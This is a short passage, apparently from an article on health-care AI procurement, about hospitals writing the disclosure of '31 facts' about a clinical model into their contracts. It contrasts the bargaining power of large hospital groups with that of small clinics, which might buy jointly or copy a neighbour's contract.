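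Hospitals can still require the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group could probably insist on results for patients over 75. A clinic with 2,000 patients has much less bargaining power, and without a federal requirement it may have to accept whatever the company offers or test the model on its own patients. Small clinics could get better terms by buying together or by copying a larger neighbour's contract.
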